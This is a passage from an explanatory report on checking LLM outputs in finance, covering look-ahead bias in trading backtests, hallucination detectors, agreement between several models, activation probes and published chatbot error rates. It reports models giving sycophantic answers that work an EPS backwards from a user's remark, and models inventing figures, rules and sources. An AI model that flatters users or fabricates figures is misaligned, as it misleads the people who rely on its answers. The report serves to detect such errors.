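*A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* (Merchant and Levy, 2025) instead uses two small helper models, one trained further on material the large model should forget and the other on material it should keep. The difference between their scores steers the large model. The method sharply reduced a 27-billion-parameter model's recall of company mergers with little downside, but it can go wrong when the helpers expect a different answer format from the large model.

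### Filtering out suspect forecasts

Another approach is to leave the model unchanged and discard forecasts that seem to come from memory. In *MemGuard-Alpha*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) built such a filter from statistics meant to detect whether a text was in a model's training data. The first version of the paper reported a Sharpe ratio of 4.11 and a 49% improvement, but the second version withdrew both figures. After corrections, no variant of the filter beat using all the forecasts, and leaving out the weakest of the seven models worked better than any variant.

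The filter failed because its scores mostly reflected which model had produced them. For a given date, the scores seemed to distinguish a model that had seen the date from one that had not, with up to 99% success. After the researchers adjusted for each model's usual score level, success fell to between 49% and 54%, about the same as chance.

### Forecasting before the answer exists

In a live test, models forecast a figure before it is published, so they cannot have memorized it. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, ran a live test called LiveMacroEval for six months. Four models with web search estimated 16 US economic indicators every hour until the official release. When the models continued for five days after the release, their estimates jumped to the published figures. In a backtest with unrestricted web search, a model can likewise look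 up the outcome, even if it has not memorized it.

GPT-5 tied with Bloomberg's consensus of professional economists. The score measures how well a model's departures from the consensus predict the share market's reaction to the release, so a model that copied the consensus would also tie. The researchers ran three checks for copying and found no evidence of it.

Forecasts can be much worse when the model can't have seen the outcome. Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) found in *ChatMacro* that ChatGPT's inflation forecasts matched existing benchmarks when a prompt simulated a past date, but were largely inaccurate and stale in real time. The models in LiveMacroEval had an easier task because they estimated figures for a month or quarter that was over or nearly over.

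Live tests take a long time to produce enough results. A six-month test covers only about six releases of a monthly indicator and two of quarterly growth. The Spanish regulator's test of chatbot portfolios lasted ten months, which was also too short to rule out luck. By the time the results are in, newer models have usually replaced the ones tested.

### What to ask about a reported trading result

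A reader should first compare the dates of the trades with the model's release date. This is safer than using the published knowledge cutoff, because FinCutBench found that some models knew facts from months after their cutoff. If the trades came before the release, the report should include a test of what the model recalls about the same companies and dates. Telling the model to ignore later events does not replace this test. If the model could search the web, the reader should also check what kept later pages out of the results.

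Choosing which shares to test can introduce hindsight even when the model has none. The FinCAD paper also tested trading in five individual shares, including Nvidia, Apple and Netflix, all of which rose enormously from 2010 to 2020. Without FinCAD, Qwen2.5-14B turned $100,000 into $1.09 million by trading Nvidia, but holding the shares would have produced $1.38 million, and holding also beat the model on the other four. A fair test draws its shares from a list fixed in advance, such as the companies that were in the index on each date, as *Can Blindfolded LLMs Still Trade?* does. Using today's index members leaves out companies that have since failed.

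Trading costs should be deducted from every strategy in a comparison. The first version of MemGuard-Alpha deducted them from the rival strategies but not from its own. It also calculated the yearly Sharpe ratio as if its 93 trading dates were consecutive days, when they were about three weeks apart. By the researchers' estimate, this made every ratio about 4.5 times too high. A reader can catch this error by checking how many separate trading dates there were and over how many years. For more than half of the forecasts, the filter removed nothing, so the filtered strategy was identical to the one it was supposed to beat.

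It also helps to know how many versions of a strategy the researchers tried, because the best of twenty worthless strategies will usually look good by chance. Roy and colleagues acknowledge examining several rules before arriving at their corrected figures. They had 277 informative trading days and estimate that they would have needed about 862 to detect an effect of the size they observed.

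## Checking the figures in a finished answer

The reader of a finished answer can check its figures in six ways. For a single answer, they run roughly from cheapest to most expensive:

1. Trace each figure to a source with a date.
2. Confirm that it belongs to the right company, period and unit.
3. Recompute every ratio.
4. Ask the question again in a new conversation, without giving an opinion.
5. Use a second model or an automatic hallucination detector.
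6. Have someone who knows the subject read the source.

For the first check, the user needs the inputs as well as the result. If a model answers only that Example Co.'s P/E is 15, the user has to ask for the share price, the EPS, and the source and date of each. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk advise requiring a source for every number, but this helps only if the user opens the source, since a model can invent sources too. EDGAR's list of filings shows whether the company has filed a newer 10-K.

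### Three wrong ratios, six checks

Example Co.'s correct P/E is 60 divided by 3.00, or 20. The table shows the result of applying each check to the three wrong answers given at the start.

| Check | Stale: 15 (EPS 4.00) | Fabricated: 16.7 (EPS 3.60) | Sycophantic: 12 (no EPS given) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace to a dated source | Caught if the source is last year's 10-K | Caught: 3.60 is in no filing | Caught if the model now gives an EPS of 5.00 |
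| Company, period, unit | Caught: 4.00 is the previous year's EPS | Nothing to compare | Nothing to compare |
| Recompute | Missed: 60 / 4.00 = 15 | Missed: 60 / 3.60 = 16.7 | Caught if the model now gives an EPS of 3.00 |
| Ask again neutrally | Missed if the model uses the same old figure | Caught if the figure changes | Caught if the 12 disappears |
| Second model or detector | Missed if it relies on the same year | Usually caught | Usually caught if it doesn't see the user's remark |
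| Person reads the latest 10-K | Caught | Caught | Caught |

The first check can miss the outdated figure, 4.00, because the latest 10-K also contains it, in the column for the previous year. The second check catches it in that case. The sycophantic answer is harder to check because the model may not give an EPS until asked. Tracing catches the error if the model then works backwards to 5.00, and recomputing catches it if the model looks up the actual figure of 3.00.

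The first three checks together catch all three errors, and for one ratio they take a few minutes. Checking an answer with 50 figures could take a whole morning, and nobody can trace every figure in thousands of filings by hand. At that scale, repeating the question, asking a second model and running a detector come first, because they take computing time but very little labour.

### How much a repeated answer proves

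Asking again in a new conversation removes the user's opinion, much as Zhao and colleagues' prompt filter was meant to do. It can also expose an invented figure if the model invents a different one the second time, but the model repeats some wrong answers unchanged.

*Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) measured how often this happens. Wang gave three small models excerpts from the filings of large US companies and about 6,100 questions that required a calculation, such as a growth rate. Each model answered every question once. It then answered eight more times each question it had got wrong and a sample of those it had got right, and Wang weighted the results to represent the full set. The last three columns of the table are calculated from the published figures.

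| Model | Same answer all eight times | Wrong among those | Wrong among the rest | Share of all wrong answers that never changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 82% | 23% | 65% | 62% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72% | 20% | 64% | 44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36% | 15% | 54% | 13% |

More than half of the answers that changed when the question was repeated were wrong, so a change is a good reason to check the filing. Consistency is weaker evidence that an answer is right, because repeating each question eight times would not have exposed most of Qwen's errors.

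These models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and Wang switched off Qwen's reasoning mode, so current models should make fewer errors. But asking a current model again still won't correct an error if it misreads the table the same way every time.

### When several models agree

A second model might avoid the first one's misreading. In *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, Gun (2026) tested how reliably agreement between models indicates a correct answer, using debt covenants. These are conditions in loan contracts, such as a rule that a company's debt may not exceed four times its earnings. Breaking one can give lenders more control over the company.

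Four models that anyone can download read the same passages from 15,600 10-K filings from 2000 to 2025, under the same instructions, and judged whether each filing stated a numerical covenant threshold. All four gave the same result for about 89% of filings. To find out how often they were right, Gun had newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI read a sample of 420 filings in full.

| Result from the four models | Filings read in full | Filings with a threshold |
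|---|---|---|
| All four found a threshold | 140 | 138 |
| The models disagreed | 60 | 48 |
| None found one, debt contract attached to the filing | 60 | 11 |
| None found one, no debt contract attached | 120 | 5 |
| None found one, and the software had selected no passages | 40 | 0 |

When all four models found a threshold, they were nearly always right. Of the 220 sampled filings in which no model found one, 16 (7%) did state a threshold. The sample deliberately included many filings with debt contracts attached, which are a small minority of filings. After adjusting for this and for some misses already known from another test, Gun estimates that about 5% of all filings in which no model found a threshold do state one, with a 95% range of 2.5% to 9.2%.

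Agreement on a finding is probably safer than agreement that there is nothing to find, because each finding came with a quotation, which the software checked against the text. When a model finds nothing, there is no quotation to check.

About 31 in every 100 filings state a threshold, and all four models missed it in about 3.7 of those 31. Someone who accepted every threshold that any of the models found would therefore have it for only (31 − 3.7) / 31, or about 88%, of the filings that state one. This share, called recall, is the most the four models could achieve together.

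### Why the models missed the same filings

Gun traced all 16 misses to rules that the four models shared:

- In eight, the clause was of a kind that the instructions didn't ask for, such as a limit on dividends tied to a financial measure.
- In five, the clause was outside the passages that the software had selected.
- In two, the threshold was a formula, and a later rule accepted only plain numbers.
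- In one, all four models found the threshold, but the sentence ran over a page break. Their quotations no longer matched the text, so the software discarded all four.

A little algebra shows why comparing models can't reveal such errors. Each model's answer can be written as

answer = true value + shared error + model's own error

Subtracting one model's answer from another's cancels the true value and any error they share, leaving only the difference between the models' own errors. For example, two models might be given Example Co.'s previous 10-K by mistake. If the true EPS is 3.00 and the old filing gives 4.00, both models answer 4.00, so they agree despite a shared error of 1.00.

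In another comparison, Gun changed one rule so that thresholds in the debt contracts attached to filings also counted. The share of filings with a threshold rose by 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points for every model, while disagreement between any two models changed by at most 0.3 points. The change also reduced the measured growth in covenant disclosure since the early 2000s from about 13 points to under 8. A researcher who looked only at the agreement rate would have had no reason to suspect that the choice of documents mattered so much.

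The 88% ceiling applies to this set of rules and to Gun's broad definition of a threshold. Under a narrower definition that counts only ordinary covenants the borrower must meet at regular dates, about 1% of the filings in which no model found anything contain one. The estimates also depend on two language models that read the filings. They agreed on 410 of the 420, but if both overlooked the same clause, the true miss rate is higher.

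Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope, because their errors tend to coincide. Gun compared twelve further models from nine developers with a reference model on 500 documents. In a typical pair, both models differed from the reference 5.5 times as often as they would have if their errors were unrelated. For two models that are each wrong 10% of the time, that would mean both are wrong 5.5% of the time instead of 1%.

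A second model is therefore most useful when it shares as little as possible with the first. The user can give it the question and have it find the filing itself, instead of passing on the first model's documents and instructions. The user doesn't need access to either model's internals. A false alarm requires only one look at the filing, and most disagreements in Gun's sample were worth checking, since at least one model had missed a threshold in 48 of the 60 filings.

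### Detectors that compare an answer with its source

A hallucination detector is usually a language model that receives an answer and its source and judges whether the source supports the answer. It doesn't need access to the internals of the model that wrote the answer. In *All That Glisters Is Not Gold* (2026), models were much better at spotting altered financial text when they could compare it with the original.

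*PHANTOM* (Ji, Seyler and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for hallucination detectors built from SEC filings. Each item has a question, a passage and an answer that is either correct or hallucinated, and people validated the original set. The original passages are about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) long. To make the task harder, the researchers surrounded each passage with more text from real filings, up to 30,000 tokens, and placed the relevant part at the beginning, middle or end.

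Ji and colleagues report that models without special training have severe difficulty with long documents. For the short passages, the best published F1 score is 0.916, according to *PHANTOM (NeurIPS 2025)*, a software company's blog post (Thrift, 2026). F1 combines the share of flagged answers that are really hallucinated with the share of hallucinated answers that are flagged, and a perfect score is 1. Llama-3.3-70B got the top score, but it also wrote the test's answers. The next model scored 0.882, and a small one did little better than guessing.

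Tests outside finance suggest that performance falls as documents get longer. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), the F1 of five detectors was 0.09 to 0.23 lower on documents of more than 5,000 characters (about two pages). In *LongNovel* (2026), which used summaries of novels, one model's accuracy fell from 58.8% at 16,000 tokens to 51.7% at 100,000. A 10-K is often longer than that, so a detector is likely to work better with the relevant page than with the whole filing.

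### Which errors a detector misses

A single score doesn't show which kinds of error a detector misses. In *Beyond Binary Detection*, Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) had a model write nine kinds of hallucinated answer to questions from PHANTOM, confirmed that 3,654 of the answers were hallucinations, and ran a detector on those. The table shows seven of the nine kinds.

| Error in the answer | Missed by the detector |
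|---|---|
| Invented regulatory requirement | 5.3% |
| Wrong number | 6.8% |
| Wrong date or period | 11.1% |
| Wrong company or other name | 17.6% |
| Unsupported inference | 26.4% |
| Faulty reasoning | 38.2% |
| Hallucination in PHANTOM's original style | 46.8% |

Example Co.'s invented EPS of 3.60 resembles the wrong-number errors, and the outdated 4.00 resembles the wrong-period errors. An EPS worked out backwards from the user's remark is closer to faulty reasoning, which the detector missed far more often. The detector also missed large departures from the correct answer more often than small ones.

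These rates may not hold for answers that are only a number. Chen and colleagues found that the hallucinated answers in PHANTOM average 76.5 words and the correct ones 35.0. Every hallucinated answer has at least 28 words, while a quarter of the correct ones have two or fewer. A detector could therefore score well by flagging long answers, but it would accept "16.7" whether or not it matched the filing.

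Unlike Ji and colleagues, Chen and colleagues found no effect of document length. The detector missed 19% to 24% of hallucinations whether the document was short or long. However, this comparison leaves out false alarms, which may be more common in longer documents and would also lower a detector's overall score.

An improved version of the detector raised accuracy from 80.2% to 95.6%. But its prompt includes the correct answer, and a user who already had the correct answer wouldn't need a detector. The test also contained only about 430 faithful answers, so flagging every answer as hallucinated would have given 89% accuracy.

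The original detector wrongly flagged about 12 of the faithful answers, or 3%. This is a rough estimate calculated from the published totals, and another table in the paper gives conflicting results by type of error. Even a 3% rate produces many false alarms when most figures are right. If 50 of 1,000 figures are wrong, a detector with these rates would flag about 39 of them, along with nearly 30 correct ones. Checking each false alarm against the filing takes a few minutes, but the 11 wrong figures the detector misses may do far more harm.

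### Detectors that read the model's internal activity

Another kind of detector ignores the text and examines the model's internal state. As a model writes, it computes several thousand numbers for each token. Wang averaged these numbers over the whole answer, at a point two-thirds of the way through the model's layers, and converted them into a score:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w* · *h* + *b*))

Here *h* is the list of averaged numbers, *w* is a list of weights and *b* is a constant. A program learns *w* and *b* from answers already marked right or wrong. The score from this method, which researchers call a probe, is close to 1 when an answer resembles past correct answers and close to 0 when it resembles past errors.

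Wang tested the probe on the hardest cases, in which the model had given the same answer all eight times. If one wrong and one right answer are picked at random, the probe ranks the wrong one as more suspicious 70% to 77% of the time, depending on the model. The best single measure based on the model's outputs, such as the probability it gave to its own words, scored 55% to 62%. Surface features of the text account for part of the probe's result, because a probe on an untrained model with random weights reached about 63% in a separate trial. That makes 63% a better baseline than the 50% expected by chance.

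The table uses the published results for Qwen to estimate the probe's benefits and drawbacks for 1,000 answers that stayed the same all eight times. About 230 of these answers are wrong.

| Answers a person reviews | Wrong answers found | False alarms | Wrong answers left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 most suspicious | 40 | 10 | 190 |
| 300 most suspicious | 135 | 165 | 95 |

At five minutes per answer, checking the false alarms takes less than an hour in the first case and almost 14 hours in the second. Reviewing 300 answers chosen at random would find only about 70 errors, so the probe roughly doubles the number found. The remaining 700 answers may still contain errors.

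An answer is worth checking when its chance of being wrong, multiplied by the time or money an error would waste, exceeds the time or money needed to check it. If a check takes five minutes and a missed error causes two hours of rework, checking saves time on average for any answer with more than about a 4% chance of being wrong. With 23% of the stable answers wrong, most of them would be worth checking. The probe helps mainly when there isn't enough time to check them all.

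The probe had its largest advantage on calculation errors and wrong signs. Its advantage was smaller when the model picked the wrong row or period, and Wang didn't measure wrong periods separately, so we don't know how well it catches outdated figures. A probe trained on one set of financial questions also did much worse on another, often worse than the simpler measures, so users need to train it on marked answers from their own task.

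The probe also requires access to the model's internals, so it can't be used with ordinary commercial chatbots. Asking the model whether its answer is true is a poor replacement. When Wang used Qwen's own verdicts to choose a fifth of its answers for review, this caught 23% of the wrong answers that never changed, hardly more than the 20% expected by chance, while the probe caught 40%.

### Models fine-tuned for finance

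Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, found that an older small model, Mistral-7B, needed more checking after further training on financial text. They trained one version on about 1,000 examples of financial writing, and a second on those plus about 2,500 examples of financial questions and calculations. The original model and both trained versions then summarised 240 financial texts, 80 of them from real 10-K filings.

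A program searched the summaries for amounts of money that were missing from the source. It flagged 5.4% of the original model's summaries, 82.5% of the first trained version's and 90.8% of the second's, though the paper's abstract gives 98% for the second. The best evidence comes from the 120 texts that contained no amounts of money, because any amount in their summaries must be invented. Among the summaries of these texts, it flagged one by the original model, compared with 97% and 90% for the trained versions.

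Training only on calculations improved the model's arithmetic. The trained version got within 1% of the right answer on 16 of 50 problems, while the original model solved none. But better arithmetic evidently doesn't teach a model when to leave a number out. The result comes from one model and mostly artificial training examples, so it is weak evidence about large commercial models. Training can also help models detect hallucinations, and Ji and colleagues found fine-tuning on PHANTOM promising for this.

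Many of the invented amounts recurred across companies. "USD 1011 million" appeared in half of the second version's summaries. Anyone who uses a model on many companies can therefore easily check for invented figures by searching all the answers for amounts that recur. This check requires no access to the model and no source documents, but it misses amounts that the model invents only once.

Li and Liu's crude detector also produced false alarms. On real 10-K excerpts that contained amounts, it flagged 35% of the original model's summaries because it mistook correctly copied figures, written in a form like "$150 million", for inventions. A reviewer who keeps opening filings and finding that the figures are correct will probably start ignoring the alarms.

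### What a person should read

If a person reviews only disagreements and flagged answers, they will miss errors that all the models share. Gun recommends also reading a random sample of the answers on which all the models agree, most importantly those that report finding nothing, such as "the filing states no covenant". The sample has to be fairly large to be reassuring. Gun found no ordinary covenants in 120 such filings without a debt contract, but could conclude only that fewer than about 3% of the remaining ones have one.

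People make mistakes too. Gun's *From Prompt to Variable* (2026), a companion study, reports a test in which two outside readers judged whether 100 corrected quotations kept their original meaning, and disagreed on 17. Two language models agreed with each other on 86 of the same 100, but on six of those 86, both readers had chosen a different answer from the models.

Some disagreements disappear once the question is precise. In the companion study, Gun used the same stored responses from one model to calculate two shares of filings that mentioned a current or past economic shock. The share was 34% when Gun counted only named events in the section on risks, and 89% when Gun added two more sections and a catch-all category. Whoever reads the source should therefore decide what counts before starting. For Example Co.'s P/E, this means choosing between basic and diluted EPS, and between the last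 financial year and the last four quarters.

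## Reading a published error rate

In September 2026, news outlets in several countries reported that chatbots get financial questions wrong 57% of the time. The figure comes from *Artificial Authority* (2026), a report by Saturn, a UK company that sells AI software to financial advisers. Saturn's in-house "Domain team" put 121 questions to 18 models, including versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot.

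*AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) describes a study with questions on debt, student loans, mortgages, pensions, inheritance tax and retirement planning. The researchers asked each question five times, producing more than 10,000 answers, and excluded one retired model from the averages.

| | Wrong or incomplete answers |
|---|---|
| All questions, average of 17 models | 57% |
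| Easiest questions | 46% |
| Hard questions | 88% |
| Free models | 63% |
| Paid models | 49% |
| Claude Opus 5 with reasoning (best overall) | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 with reasoning, hard questions | 67% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (worst free model) | 82% |

Some of the errors could have been expensive. Begeek's *Conseils financiers* (2026) reports that one model invented a rule allowing graduates to pause their student loan repayments by moving abroad, when moving can increase the monthly payments. In *غالبية الاستشارات المالية عبر الذكاء الاصطناعي «خاطئة»*, a Financial Times story in Arabic, شبلي (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 made a mistake about pension tax that could have cost a saver a £17,500 charge. The story doesn't name the tax rule, so readers can't use it to check the example.

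### What counts as an error

An answer passed only if it contained every figure, rule, warning and deadline that Saturn required. A model that correctly gave Example Co.'s P/E as 20 could therefore fail for leaving out the date of the earnings. Randall describes the failed answers as "incorrect or incomplete", but Professional Adviser, in *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* (2026), and شبلي call them all wrong.

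Randall reports what share of failures fell into each of four categories. The last column below estimates each category's share of all answers by multiplying its share of failures by 57%, the overall failure rate. This assumes that each failed answer belongs to only one category.

| Reason for failing | Share of failures | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Left out a required figure, limit or deadline | 18.4% | 10.5% |
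| Incomplete in some other way | 37.1% | 21.1% |
| Invented a rule | 6.1% | 3.5% |
| Used outdated rules | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| Other reasons | 36.1% | 20.6% |

On this estimate, 43% of the answers were correct and complete, 32% were incomplete and 25% had some other fault. Quoting the combined 57% as a hallucination rate overstates the share of answers with invented rules by a factor of about 16. But an error rate of 25%, which excludes the incomplete answers, would be too low for many purposes, because leaving out a deadline can harm a user as much as getting it wrong.

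Requiring every point also makes long answers much harder to get right. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of including each required point, and its omissions are independent. It would pass 53% of questions that need six points and only 12% of those that need 20. These rates are close to the models' 54% on the easiest questions and 12% on the hard ones. The hard questions also involved interacting tax rules, so length probably doesn't explain the whole difference, but the pass rate alone isn't enough to tell how much each factor contributed. Giving partial credit can change scores a lot, as it did on Vals AI's Finance Agent test.

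MoneyWeek's *Can you rely on artificial intelligence for financial advice?* reports a test in which Investing Insiders, a UK financial education company, asked AI tools 100 questions. The company graded 56% of the answers correct, 27% misleading and 17% incorrect. The error rate is therefore 17% or 44%, depending on whether misleading answers count as errors.

Investing Insiders also reports that the tools gave "incorrect answers" to 70% of the questions on major life events and purchases, such as buying a first home. If "incorrect" means the same here as in the 17% figure, this group contained at most 24 of the 100 questions, since 70% of a larger group would be more than 17 answers. Otherwise, the 70% must include misleading answers too. Some of the errors are easy to recognise, such as the US figures for deposits and mortgages that the tools often gave even when the prompt asked for UK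 ones.

### Who marked the answers

In a test like Saturn's, the error rate depends heavily on who writes the list of required points. A financial adviser may consider a warning essential because advisers normally have to give it, while a user with a quick question might not notice its absence. Adding one warning to the list can turn a correct answer into a failure even though the model hasn't changed.

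Randall doesn't report who marked Saturn's answers or how often two markers agreed. The two outside readers in Gun's companion study disagreed even on narrow questions. If markers disagreed as often on whether answers were complete, a difference of a few points between two models could depend on who marked the answers.

Publishing the questions, the required points and some marked answers would let outsiders judge whether the standard is reasonable. A second marker who doesn't know which model wrote each answer would also help, especially if the first marker works for the company that commissioned the test.

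### How hard the questions were

The average model passed 54% of Saturn's easiest questions, which tested general financial knowledge and needed no calculation, and 12% of the hard ones. The overall pass rate therefore depends on the test's mix of easy and hard questions. The table below applies these two pass rates to hypothetical tests of 100 questions.

| Easy questions | Hard questions | Passed | Overall error rate |
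|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 49.8 | 50% |
| 74 | 26 | 43.1 | 57% |
| 50 | 50 | 33.0 | 67% |
| 10 | 90 | 16.2 | 84% |

The models' knowledge is the same in the first row and the last. Saturn's real test may also have included questions of medium difficulty, so its mix may differ from the one in the second row.

The mix of questions can make a better model look worse. Opus 5 passed 33% of the hard questions, nearly three times the average. But if that figure were compared with the average model's 43% on the full set, Opus 5 would look weaker. Two models' error rates are comparable only if both answered the same questions under the same marking rules.

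An overall rate is also a poor estimate of the risk for a particular user. The rate for easy questions is more relevant to someone who asks what compound interest is than to someone who asks how a pension withdrawal interacts with several tax allowances, who needs the rate for hard questions. To estimate how often chatbots give the public wrong answers, a tester would have to weight the questions by how often people ask them.

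### Whether the model could decline or search

A test that marks answers only as pass or fail usually treats "I don't know" as a failure, even though it does less harm than an invented answer. Patronus, a company that tests AI models, counted wrong answers and missing answers separately in a 2023 test on financial documents. Fortune (2023) reported that in one setup, Meta's Llama 2 was wrong on 70% of the questions, gave no answer to 11% and was right on 19%. Its error rate could be reported as 70%, as 81% if missing answers count as errors, or as 79% if only the questions it answered are included. Llama 2 is obsolete, but the same choice applies to current tests, and the right measure depends on how heavily a user would penalize a wrong answer.

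The reader also needs to know whether the models could search the web, which Randall doesn't report for Saturn's test. Without search, a model has to answer questions about this year's tax allowances from memory, so its error rate may not apply to someone who uses it with search. Only 2.3% of the failures involved outdated guidance, but this doesn't show that the models could search, because most of the rules may not have changed recently. شبلي reports that some answers ignored upcoming tax changes. A model with search can make that mistake too if it finds only the current rule.

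Products with the same underlying model can have different error rates. *Can AI replace financial advice?* describes a test by the UK consumer organisation Which? that included both Google Gemini and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries in ordinary search results. An error rate for one may not apply to the other.

### Which models, and how many questions

Saturn's average gives every model the same weight, regardless of how many people use it. Free models failed 63% of the time and paid ones 49%, so an average of 57% implies that about ten of the 17 models were free. With five free models and 12 paid ones, the average would have been about 53% at the same failure rates.

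The worst free model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was also one of the older ones. Without search, it would probably not know about UK tax changes announced after February 2025. Anthropic released its successor, Haiku 5.5, about three weeks after Professional Adviser reported Saturn's results, so the 82% failure rate soon described a superseded model. According to شبلي, newer models did better than older ones in Saturn's test. An old model's error rate still matters to people who use that model.

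A test of trading skill has the opposite problem, because a newer model may remember the prices it is supposed to predict.

The 10,000 answers come from only 121 questions, so the sample is smaller than it looks. If a model always got the same result on all five runs of a question, the repeats would add no information, and Opus 5's pass rate of 61% would have a 95% range of about 52% to 70%. If the runs were independent, the range would be about 57% to 65%. The true range is probably in between. This is precise enough to distinguish Opus 5 from Haiku 4.5, which passed 18%, but not from a model that passed 58%.

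Smaller tests are much less precise. Which? asked five chatbots 15 questions each, so on a simple count of right answers, one question would change a chatbot's score by almost 7 points. VICE reported on a study by the Walter Bradley Center in which ChatGPT-4o came first among four chatbots with 5 out of 12, or 42%, with a 95% range of about 15% to 72%. This score is close to Saturn's average of 43% by coincidence. The questions, marking and models were all different, so the similarity isn't evidence that models stopped improving. In the Center's study, Grok 3 made an unambiguous error when it added $3,700 and $200 and got $4,900.

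### Who gains from the result

Saturn's customers include more than 750 advice firms and 6,500 advisers, according to Randall. These firms compete with free chatbots for people seeking financial guidance, so a high error rate for chatbots is useful to them. According to Baxter, in *Saturn targets £800 advice journey with AI operating system*, Saturn was also due to launch Project OS, an "operating system" for advice firms, in September, the same month as the report. Saturn's founders said a full round of advice typically costs about £2,000, and they want to cut this to £800.

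The company sells AI to regulated advisers, so it could also benefit from either of two regulatory changes it has raised. Its chief executive, Amal Jolly, told the Financial Times that people who get advice from AI lack some of the protection they would have with a human adviser, and called on the UK regulator to act quickly. In its summary of the report, Saturn asks whether moving from "excessive regulation" to guardrails for language models would give more people access to advice.

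The 57% may still be right, but Saturn's commercial interest is a reason to look more closely at the choices that affect it, mainly the decision to count incomplete answers as failures. Saturn could make the comparison more informative by publishing its own software's score on the same 121 questions, marked by someone outside the company. Outside marking is even more important when a ranking puts the sponsor's product first.

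### Tests of advice instead of facts

Some encouraging headlines come from studies that didn't count factual errors. Vereckey's MIT Sloan School of Management article, *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, describes research on the financial advice AI tools give. The tools encouraged people to save more, diversify and take less risk as they got older. But they often failed to adjust properly when someone lost a job, and they let portfolios drift instead of rebalancing them. The advice also varied with the prompt, including with the user's gender and financial literacy.

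This doesn't contradict Saturn's result. A model can sensibly tell a 30-year-old to put more into a pension, which would count in its favour in a study of saving behaviour, and then fail Saturn's test by giving the wrong limit on tax-free contributions.

Studies of advice can also have conflicting results because they use different benchmarks. In King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026), most of the models recommended safer portfolios than professional advisers did, but this did little to reduce long-term volatility. Winder and colleagues concluded that chatbots increase investors' risk, but they compared the portfolios with a global share fund rather than advisers' recommendations.

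The King's researchers estimate that following AI advice could cost an investor up to £42,000 per £100,000 over 20 years. This is the largest loss in the study, not the typical one. If £100,000 grows by 5% a year, it becomes about £265,000 after 20 years. Ending up with £42,000 less means growth of about 4.1% a year, a difference of about 0.9 percentage points.

### What human advisers would score

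An error rate of 57% is more alarming if human advisers would fail 5% of the same questions than if they would fail 40%. Randall gives no score for human advisers on Saturn's questions. A perfect score is the wrong benchmark, because even the experts in the test by Jiang and colleagues got some questions wrong, though they did far better than the models.

The consultancy Aon ran real clients' cases through AI on its in-house platform and compared the output with the advisers' reports and call transcripts, according to Corporate Adviser. At its best, the AI explained things clearly and could have worked alongside a human adviser. It also made calculation errors, gave inconsistent recommendations and presented speculation as fact. However, a comparison that treats the adviser's recommendation as the correct answer can't reveal the adviser's own mistakes. To find those, a third party would have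 to mark the AI's advice and the adviser's without knowing which was which.

The comparison should also include the cost of the advice. In the King's study, advisers' fees erased much of the advantage of their portfolios. In the illustration above, an annual fee of about 0.9% would cancel all of the advisers' advantage. For many people, the alternative to a chatbot is a web search or a guess, not a £2,000 session with an adviser, so a useful test would also give the same questions to members of the public who can look things up but can't use AI.
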